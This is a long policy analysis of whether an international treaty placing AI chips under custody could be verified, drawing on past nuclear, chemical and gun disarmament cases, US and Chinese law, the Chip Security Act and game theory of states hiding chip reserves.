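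According to a former official (IAEA, 2003), checking completeness became routine after the agency's board requested it for South Africa. In 1997 the board also approved a model "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It covers everything from uranium mines to waste, as well as factories that make sensitive equipment and research that involves no nuclear material.

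IAEA analysts now evaluate a state as a whole. They check whether its imports, production and stocks of nuclear material match the declared use, and whether the equipment it buys fits its declared programme. They also examine every plausible way the state could obtain bomb material, and ask it to explain inconsistencies. If they find no sign of diverted or undeclared material and resolve every serious question, the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

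This is an inference from an unsuccessful search, so its strength depends on how likely the search was to find something. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a probability *p* that a state has a hidden programme, and that inspectors would find such a programme with probability *d*. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is:

*p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

A government that sees a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden programme should lower its estimate to about 5% if a search that would catch 80% of such programmes finds nothing, but only to 15% if the search would catch 30%. A government that started at 60% would still be at 23% after the better search. Two governments can therefore read the same inspection report and reasonably disagree about whether to trust a treaty.

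For most states with nuclear inspection agreements, the IAEA has not concluded that they have declared all their nuclear material. In 2024 it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a full inspection agreement and the additional protocol. For 61 others it could vouch only for declared material. The conclusion has to be renewed every year. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency again couldn't reach it for Ukraine, because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the declared material.

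A chip treaty could copy this method by comparing factory output, memory deliveries, electricity use and the chip register. But the IAEA often needs years to reach its conclusion, even for states that cooperate, while the MIRI agreement gives states 120 days to find and register their chips.

### Iraq's hidden weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave it 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had to find and destroy them, thought inspections might take as little as 90 days. The inspections continued, with a four-year gap, until 2003.

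Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back another 85, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). It also declared no biological weapons, although it had them. Inspectors destroyed all 48 declared missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, among other items (UNSCOM 1998). Most of the chemical weapons destruction was finished by June 1994. However, destroying these weapons didn't show that Iraq had declared everything.

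In August 1995 the general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes defected to Jordan, and Iraq responded by handing over a large cache of documents. In its *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), UNSCOM admits that it had been "very substantially misled" for its first four years. It had to withdraw favourable conclusions it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

Iraq fooled UNSCOM even though UNSCOM had far stronger powers than a chip inspectorate is likely to get. Its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, interview people, copy records and order flights by an American U-2 spy plane. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, says such powers are unlikely to be a model for future inspections because they resulted from a war.

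Iraq also made its disarmament hard to verify when, in 1991, it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had kept back. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces UNSCOM's accounts for 29,662 chemical munitions that Iraq said it had destroyed this way. Inspectors accepted that about 13,660 had been destroyed, but couldn't account for 15,900 that Iraq said it had melted. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

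Some gaps looked dangerous. Iraq said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent and that the agent would have decayed by then. Inspectors tested some similar shells in 1998 and found that the agent was still 94% to 97% pure after seven years.

After the United States invaded in 2003, searchers found no large stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Over the following years, troops found about 5,000 chemical munitions left over from before 1991. So Iraq had got rid of most of what inspectors couldn't account for, but had no convincing way to show it. The IAEA had got the nuclear question right before the invasion. Kelley writes that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the agency thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme. But by then the American government wasn't willing to accept that answer.

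### Syria's undeclared bombs

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate. Syria missed the early shipping deadlines, but the last of the declared chemicals left by sea in June 2014, nine months after it agreed to give them up. That was fast for a country in a civil war. Destroying them all took until January 2016, about 18 months longer than planned.

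In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, which was strong evidence that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons had been incomplete. But the OPCW couldn't find the remaining weapons while Bashar al-Assad's government was in power. Newsday reports that Syria had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspected about 100 more.

Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government wanted to find his chemical weapons. Even so, it took inspectors until May 2026 to report dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to Army Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026), these include the types of weapon used near Damascus in 2013 and at Khan Shaykhun. Inspectors had visited just over 20 sites since March 2025. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*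 (2026) warn that more weapons may be buried.

Syria is a discouraging precedent for chip treaties because the quick removal of its declared chemical stock was such weak evidence of the government's honesty. A state could move 98% of its chips into monitored data centres on time to relieve pressure while keeping a reserve, as Syria did with its chemicals. The case also suggests that a cooperative new government may struggle to find what a few officials of an earlier one hid, and the same could happen with hidden chips.

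### Australia's gun buyback

These weapons all belonged to governments. Small clusters of AI chips belong to many private owners, so Australia's gun buyback may be a better guide to how a treaty would collect them. After a gunman killed 35 people in Tasmania in April 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns. It bought the guns from their owners, collecting about 650,000 in the 12 months from October 1996.

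Researchers often estimate that this was a fifth of all guns in the country, which implies a total of about 3.25 million. But most of the country's guns were still legal. Judging how complete the programme was requires the share of *banned* guns that owners gave up, which nobody knows because several states hadn't required owners to register rifles and shotguns.

Australia's criminal intelligence agency estimated after the buyback that the country had more than 260,000 illegal guns. If all of them were banned guns that owners had kept in 1997, the buyback collected about 71% of the banned guns. The true share could be higher, because some of the illegal guns were probably unregistered guns of legal types, or lower, because the agency calls its estimate conservative. Critics have cited an estimate that owners surrendered only 20% of the banned semi-automatic rifles. That rate can't be right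 for all banned guns, because it would mean there had been 3.25 million of them, as many as the usual estimate for guns of every kind.

Even a popular programme that paid owners fairly may therefore have left a substantial share uncollected. Chips should be easier to collect, since companies and universities keep accounts and servers are harder to hide than rifles. But a treaty that needs 98.5% coverage would have to do much better than 71%, and the MIRI agreement allows a third of the time.

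### What cooperation changed

Iraq and Syria gave up their declared weapons fairly quickly even though both were cheating. Cooperation made much more difference to how soon others could trust the declarations than to how soon the declared weapons were given up. South Africa let inspectors visit every site they asked to see and went back through old records with them. Kelley estimates examining South Africa's weapons programme took about 30 person-days in the field, plus hundreds for the uranium accounts. Nuclear inspections in Iraq took about 3,000 person-days from 1991 to 1995 alone. Iraq had a larger and more complicated programme, so cooperation doesn't explain the whole difference.

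North Korea is the clearest contrast with South Africa, because the IAEA was checking both countries' first declarations at about the same time. North Korea cooperated well at first, but cooperated less after inspectors found inconsistencies. In 1993 it refused them access to two sites. Ten years later the IAEA still couldn't say whether North Korea's declaration was complete.

Even when both sides want an agreement, they may not use the verification tools they develop together. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to verify cuts in bomb material without revealing weapon designs. They developed "information barriers", machines that would check a secret object and show inspectors only whether it passed. The three declared the project a success but never used the machines to verify cuts. According to Kelley, one obstacle was the risk of leaking designs to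 inspectors from other countries. AI companies would have similar worries about their models, and governments might not install the network taps described earlier even if a prototype worked.

### How far chips resemble weapons

Governments can lock up chemical weapons without disrupting the economy, but companies use AI chips around the clock and earn money from them, so moving or sealing chips is much more expensive. There is a precedent for monitoring them in place instead. South Africa was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium for making medical isotopes, under IAEA inspection. But inspectors can check that uranium is still in a container more easily than they can check what a chip is computing.

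Chips are also in more places. Syria declared 26 locations, and South Africa's first list of nuclear facilities had fewer than 20 entries. Epoch AI knows of 99 large data centres, which together hold fewer than half of the world's AI chips, and there could be thousands of smaller clusters. A chip inspectorate would find it easier to start than UNSCOM did, because the largest sites are so conspicuous, but it would find the work much harder to finish because of the smaller clusters.

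South Africa's pilot enrichment plant had already shut down when inspectors arrived, so the total they were checking no longer changed. The stock of AI chips, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would grow almost sevenfold during a two-year investigation like South Africa's. The first count would soon be useless unless inspectors also monitored the chip factories.

Nuclear and chemical weapons leave traces. UNSCOM's laboratories found breakdown products of the nerve agent VX on pieces of warheads that Iraq had destroyed and said it had never filled with chemical agents. AI chips leave no comparable residue in a room once they are removed. This may matter less than it seems. Kelley thinks environmental samples added little in Iraq, where the IAEA's own laboratory contaminated some of them and caused false alarms. Documents were much more useful, and a large AI project would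 produce plenty of those too.

Uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years, so a hidden stock is just as dangerous decades later, but most AI chips may fail after about five years of heavy use. If a treaty controlled new production, the number of missing old chips would gradually stop mattering, unless better algorithms first made the surviving chips more dangerous. A verdict that took 18 years would be useless for chips, because the danger is greatest in the first few years.

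Chip inspectors might do better, mainly because chips come from a few companies that record their sales. Similar records helped in Iraq, where inspectors could search for machines by serial number because Western intelligence agencies had tracked the country's purchases of equipment for enriching uranium. Australia had no such list for many of its guns. But inspectors need the sellers' governments to share the records. South Africa kept the names of its foreign uranium suppliers secret, and in 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about what Iraq had bought.

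## Obstacles within countries

Unlike the weapons in most past disarmament programmes, AI chips belong mostly to companies, which bought them with money from shareholders and lenders. A government that signed a custody treaty would have to impose it on some of the world's richest firms while obeying its own laws and answering to its voters.

### Who would lose money

Custody alone would cost the owners of large data centres fairly little if the monitoring equipment adds less than 10% to the price of the hardware, as its designers hope. The owners would lose far more if the treaty then restricted what the chips could do or required them to be switched off.

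By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. If a treaty froze AI at its present level, the companies would still owe rent on buildings they had leased because they expected to grow. Smaller cloud firms that had borrowed to buy chips might default, leaving their lenders with the loss.

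Chipmakers would lose future sales. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua. Plan A would let the company keep selling to licensed customers, but the MIRI agreement would remove one of the main reasons to buy more chips, because nobody could train larger models.

Investors would probably react long before a treaty took effect. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal. A week earlier, the Nasdaq Composite share index had fallen 5.5% in a day. Reuters reported that investors' worries included the chance that the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. Serious treaty negotiations would be much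 worse news for these companies, and a fall in share prices would hurt ordinary savers too.

Users would lose the benefits of better AI, and perhaps some existing services until the verification equipment was ready. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits among the downsides of their agreement, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead in AI. They think the danger of superintelligence justifies these downsides.

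The estimate for Plan A is much smaller, but it covers only the cost of regulating chips, not the profits that companies would lose because the plan slows AI down. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten guesses that the plan's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He notes that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year, which would cancel out a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

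Both proposals offer incentives to countries. Scher and colleagues suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while Plan A would give middle powers a share of the world's computing power. Compensating companies could cost far more. At 2025 prices, buying the small clusters in the earlier example would cost $60 billion and buying the world's whole stock of AI chips would cost $1.5 trillion, though newer chips provide computing power more cheaply.

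Governments could instead pay owners for the time their chips are idle. If a chip lasts five years, a year of idleness wastes about a fifth of its price, or $12 billion for the small clusters and $300 billion for the whole stock. Neither figure includes lost profits or the cost of empty buildings. A treaty that seals only small clusters and monitors the rest therefore looks affordable for large governments, but a long shutdown of everything does not.

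### What the law already allows

The US government has demanded information about computing clusters before. In 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report the location and size of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold was equal to about 50,000 H100s, roughly 3,000 times the MIRI agreement's limit, so a treaty would need a rule that covers far smaller clusters. Congress must also periodically renew the act's main powers.

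Searches are harder, because the Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to have consent or a warrant before it inspects private premises. In 2001 the Supreme Court applied this even to police who pointed a thermal camera at a house from the street. For chemical weapons inspections, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets international inspectors enter American sites with the owner's consent or an administrative warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal one. A chip treaty would need a similar law. The 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and a similar clause in a chip law would make challenge inspections much less reassuring to China.

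Licensing might be simpler. Federal inspectors can already visit licensed gun dealers without a warrant, and Congress could make inspections a condition of owning AI chips. Congress could also pay informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill the Senate passed in May 2026 that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Under a treaty, the same kind of reward could go to people who report undeclared clusters.

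The U.S. government can take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation, but it needs authority from Congress. When President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War without that authority, the Supreme Court ordered him to return them. Even monitoring could lead to claims for compensation. In 1982 the Court ruled that New York owed landlords compensation for forcing them to accept cable-television equipment on their buildings, and chip owners might make the same argument about permanent cameras and network taps.

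Emergency powers would fill only part of the gap. The main emergency law on economic matters lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, but it probably wouldn't let him order an American company to move its own chips from one American site to another. Congress would therefore have to grant most of the necessary powers before a 120-day period began, or the United States would probably miss the deadline.

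China's government faces fewer legal obstacles. Its intelligence law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets it requisition civilian property with compensation. China also admits international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chinese companies would have little chance of blocking custody in court, so custody would depend mainly on whether the leadership wanted it.

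The European Union has no register of chips, but it already collects some useful data. Most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 380 H100s, must report their energy use every year. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Member states control police searches and national security, so all 27 would have to act to put chips into custody.

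European governments have already accepted something like custody for a valuable industrial material. Under the 1957 Euratom treaty, the European Community formally owns the bomb-usable nuclear material in its members' civilian industries, while companies keep the right to use it. European inspectors can visit the sites at any time. However, the nuclear industry was new when governments agreed to this.

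### The Chip Security Act

The United States has debated a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would make companies verify that exported AI chips haven't been smuggled elsewhere. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a later version by the bill's sponsor, the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. This could be a periodic on-site audit, a statement from a trusted American company that it still controls the chips, or a remote location check.

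| | Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Exported data-centre AI chips | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Chips inside the United States | Exempt | Included |
| What the checks show | Whether chips may have been diverted | Where chips are and what they are doing |
| Switching chips off | The act can't be used to require a kill switch | Required if inspectors can't verify the chips' use |
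| Register of locations | Optional | Compulsory |
| Who sees the results | The exporter and the US government | Rival governments too |
| Deadline | One year | 120 days |

Even this met strong resistance. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill's "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms, arguing that they could undermine global trust in American chips (SIA, 2026). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the same concern if Congress does not calibrate such policies carefully. Nvidia campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

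*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that a location check could be a software update that shows where a chip is to within about 50 miles and nothing about what it is computing. Trade groups had objected that some data centres have no internet connection, but CAIS Action Fund says those sites could use audits instead. It also accuses the industry of circular reasoning, since companies resist deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to doubt it.

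The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. But on 30 November it announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location-tracking software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

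The bill had broad support even before the Nvidia scandal. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a committee vote of 42 to 0 in March 2026, and Dorsey (2026) argued for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. But broad support does not guarantee passage. The earlier Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, had supporters in both parties, but Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill.

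*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act. A senator put the company's spending on that campaign at $5 million. Nvidia now earns that much about every six minutes, so it could afford to fight secure custody much harder.

The politics changed when the scandal linked Huang to a suspected Chinese spy. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman they needed had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but Congress had not yet held the final votes and the president had not signed the bill.

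The act is only mildly encouraging as a test of willingness to accept custody. Congress took 19 months to get this far with a measure that exempts every chip on American soil. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee that approved it, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Politicians who want to track chips to keep them from China won't necessarily agree to let China track American chips.

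Industry pressure may also have weakened the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic without legal experience, compares the 2025 text with the version that the House committee approved in March. The deadline for the first mechanisms went from 180 days to a year, and stronger ones might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes. Rehman also points out that a compulsory register of exported chips would be very useful for verifying a later treaty.

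Foster plans to go further next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that his next bill would require licences to operate advanced chips and require each chip to verify its licence before connecting. This would be much closer to custody, because the authorities could disable a chip as well as find it.

### Would chip control lead to general surveillance?

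Several critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". They fear that a government able to track every AI chip would end up watching everybody's computers.

Alexander replies that the rules would apply to a few factories, their corporate customers and the data centres that house the chips. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary people don't own one. He compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections. These controls cause a lot of paperwork but haven't created a police state. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' customers and have outside laboratories test their chips, and hardly anybody objected.

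Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices instead of AI chips would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, and Alexander thinks nobody could gather that many in secret. He concedes that if production of consumer devices doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or require them to use chips that can't train AI. He also accepts that Plan A's ban on training new models with downloadable weights would be a real loss of freedom.

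The best answer to Alexander comes from Scher and colleagues, who themselves want to control chips. If algorithms keep improving, they warn, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. MIRI's estimate that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware gives a rough idea of how soon this could matter:

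| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Time until one PC can do what 16 H100s do today |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10 to 13 years |
| 3-fold | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.7 to 2.2 years |

These times are probably too short, because a PC has little memory and small machines may benefit less from new methods. A cluster of 16 H100s also isn't known to be dangerous. But at the faster rates, a government would have to choose within a few years between monitoring home computers and abandoning the limit.

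Scher and colleagues would avoid that choice by restricting research, which means monitoring people instead of machines. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal limits and transparency. They also argue that the present race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely soon.

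The comparison with medicines also fits declared chips better than hidden ones. Registering pharmacies is unobtrusive, but Alexander notes that the ban on cocaine led to unannounced raids and street searches. Looking for clusters of 16 chips could mean searching the electricity records of many innocent businesses. He is probably right about the early years of a plan that concentrates on large data centres, but his case is much weaker for a treaty with very low limits that has to last for decades.

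### Political signals in 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This suggests some support for tools that custody would need, but the signatories did not ask for anyone to take control of chips. IFP calls "pacing" vague and proposes a version under which AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Its recommendations include a data centre built to be fully verifiable and better government visibility into chip sales. Both would make custody easier without committing anyone to it.

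Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His rules would apply to a few well-known companies, so a government could enforce them without knowing where every chip is.

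Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The accusation could do more damage to a custody treaty, because moving small clusters into large data centres would make their owners depend on the big cloud companies, which could also more easily afford the security. Sacks also opposed a bill in January that would have given Congress more control over chip exports, so his objections aren't limited to rules favoured by AI companies.

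The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report plans for investigations into Nvidia and AI companies, and more than two dozen members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. This makes regulation more likely. But a formal treaty needs 67 Senate votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it even if every Democrat did. The president could sign a less formal agreement without those votes, but he would still need Congress for new powers and money.

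Public opinion favours caution, though polls are weak evidence of support for custody itself. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll in November that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But their answers don't show whether they were worried about superintelligence or their electricity bills. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests.

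Opposition to data centres could even make custody harder, because people who live near the larger sites may object even if the relocated chips are arriving under a treaty. National policy favours building more. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which the White House says will allow more data centres. Ten days earlier, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang after Trump and his vice president pressed its directors.

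Plan A's supporters don't expect it to pass in the current political climate. In the scenario, the idea stays politically unrealistic until 2028 or 2029, when AI has become alarming enough to change governments' minds. Decisions made before then could still determine how quickly custody begins. If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month and the Commerce Department starts the optional register by the one-year deadline, the department could have records of most of America's exported AI computing power by 2029, but it would still have no such register of chips inside the United States.

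## Obstacles between states

A government that overcame opposition at home would still need a deal with a rival, and the rival would anticipate it. Chips are easiest to hide before anyone has to declare them, so each side has a reason to hide some once it expects a treaty.

### Why negotiating a treaty encourages hiding

Suppose two states expect to sign a custody treaty, and each must decide beforehand whether to keep a secret reserve of chips. The scores below are invented. The first number in each cell is state A's score, and the second is state B's.

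| | B declares everything | B hides a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **A declares everything** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hides a reserve** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states are honest, they get a treaty that works. A state that hides chips from an honest rival does slightly better, because it also has a head start if the treaty fails. If both hide chips, neither can trust the treaty. Whatever one state does, the other scores one point more by hiding chips, so both hide and end up with 1 point each instead of 3. The LessWrong post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work.

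Now suppose that a hidden reserve comes to light with probability *p*, and that discovery costs the cheater *F* points. Hiding gains one point but costs *p* × *F* on average, so honesty pays if:

*p* × *F* > 1

With a penalty of 5 points, a detection chance above 20% is enough. With a penalty of 2, it has to be above 50%.

Some governments would hide chips out of fear rather than ambition. Suppose a working treaty is worth 4 points to each side and hiding chips from an honest rival is worth 3, with the other scores unchanged and no penalty. A state then does better by being honest only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to be hiding chips. Two governments that both want an honest treaty could still cheat because each suspects the other.

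Slow talks make these obstacles worse. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 3.6% of the computing power added worldwide in 2025, and its low estimate is 1.4%. The table shows the highest coverage a treaty could start with if a state diverted new chips at those rates during the talks. It assumes that no chips were missing when the talks began and that the stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

| Length of talks | 1.4% of new chips diverted | 3.6% of new chips diverted |
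|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.2% | 97.8% |
| 2 years | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| 3 years | 98.7% | 96.6% |

At the higher rate, coverage would fall below Plan A's 98.5% after about seven months. Most of the loss in coverage would come in the first year, because new chips quickly outnumber old ones, but the number of hidden chips would keep growing. A determined government could probably divert more chips than smugglers do.

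A hurried deal would leave less time for this, but also less time to build registers and train inspectors. The scenario in josefely's post starts after a "warning shot", an event that alarms governments without destroying them.

### What tracking, amnesties and penalties would change

Early tracking helps in both versions of the game. It raises the chance of detection, and it also gives each side less reason to suspect the other, but only if the governments share the records. If tracking from the factory began two years before signing, a state that wanted a reserve would have to build it mostly from ageing chips.

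An amnesty would help with chips that a state has already hidden. In the first table, the chance of detection is 40% and the penalty is 5. A state that is hiding chips from an honest rival can expect 4 − 2 = 2 points. If it confesses and is penalized, it gets 3 − 5 = −2, so it keeps hiding them. With an amnesty, it would get 3 by confessing, which is better than the 2 it expects from hiding. Chinese companies with smuggled chips are in a similar position, and the United States might have to promise not to punish them if it wants a complete declaration from China.

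However, a state that expects an amnesty can hide chips without penalty and decide later whether to declare them. The amnesty should therefore happen once, end early and cover only chips acquired before its announcement.

Violations are hard to punish because no court can fine the United States or China. Each can only punish the other directly, and usually harms itself in doing so. Under Plan A the ultimate penalty is destroying the rival's new data centres, which would invite retaliation. Neither country would do that over 5,000 missing chips, so small violations might go unpunished unless the treaty also has small penalties. The MIRI agreement has more levels of penalty, with "protective actions" that would start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware.

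### Military and intelligence computing

The United States and China both want AI for their armed forces. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting and command among the uses that could bring a military advantage. Neither government would want its rival's inspectors watching this work, so both might ask to exempt military and intelligence sites.

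Even a small exemption could defeat the purpose of the treaty. One percent of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents is 500,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 12 days. China hides the same number in the cheating branch of the Plan A scenario. Deciding which sites are military would also be hard, because the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which also serve civilian customers.

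Inspectors could count military chips without learning what they compute. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. For chips, the United Nations brief on verification suggests tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the links between chips. These would show how heavily the chips were used and how much data they exchanged, but not the content of that data. If the links were slow enough, a rival state could be fairly confident that a military cluster wasn't training a very large model.

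The brief also proposes neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. These might suit joint safety tests, but armed forces are unlikely to run a targeting system in a building their rival helps guard.

A register of chips is sensitive. According to the brief, even basic facts about location and capacity could reveal strategic information, and in a war the addresses of the largest data centres would be a list of targets. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities to be difficult in the near term.

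### Exposing company secrets

Companies have a similar worry about inspectors who can see what their chips are computing. Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But Chinese rules don't give independent evaluators continuing access to a lab while it develops a model, and in the United States such access is only a proposal. Under a treaty, both countries would have to accept more intrusion from foreign inspectors than they now impose on their own companies.

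Plan A avoids part of the problem because developers would have to publish their research anyway, but that does not protect customers' data. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that the plan would let at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody stores their conversations. The project replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of chips ran under that guarantee.

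Better hardware might make it possible to prove that a data centre is following the rules without exposing anything else. Among the experts whose estimates appear in the United Nations brief, the most optimistic expect such hardware to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

### Unequal stocks

The United States has far more chips to hide than China. If the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, five American companies own about 35 million, based on their share at the end of 2025, and China has perhaps 5 million. If each side hid 1%, the United States would have a reserve of 350,000 and China would have 50,000. China could therefore reasonably demand more complete coverage of American chips than it offers for its own, and the United States would probably resent this.

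The two sides also want different things from a deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China with access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to put off Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog described the plan as the United States giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of safety research, while knowing that China "will cheat at the margins and eventually leave".

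Plan A expects China to want a deal because it is behind in AI. The critic who raised the privacy problem doubts that China sees itself that way. The critic estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up or didn't recognise the danger of being a few months behind, but replied that the United States would then have more reason to sign.

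In his July interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Regulating first would also reduce China's incentive to hide chips during long talks, since the first steps wouldn't require talks. But if he is wrong about the dependence, the United States would give up its lead.

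### Who decides when the evidence is ambiguous?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the same critic's response to the AI Futures Project, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it includes a lot about making chips visible and letting each side destroy the other's, but very little about how the two governments would decide what to allow.

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China's president agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic compares this to scheduling a regular Cuban Missile Crisis, and argues that governments sign agreements to avoid settling every dispute by force. World Trade Organization rules, for example, are supposed to produce different outcomes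 than raw power would. The critic suspects that Plan A leaves out a procedure for settling such disputes because any tie-breaker acceptable to one side would be unacceptable to the other.

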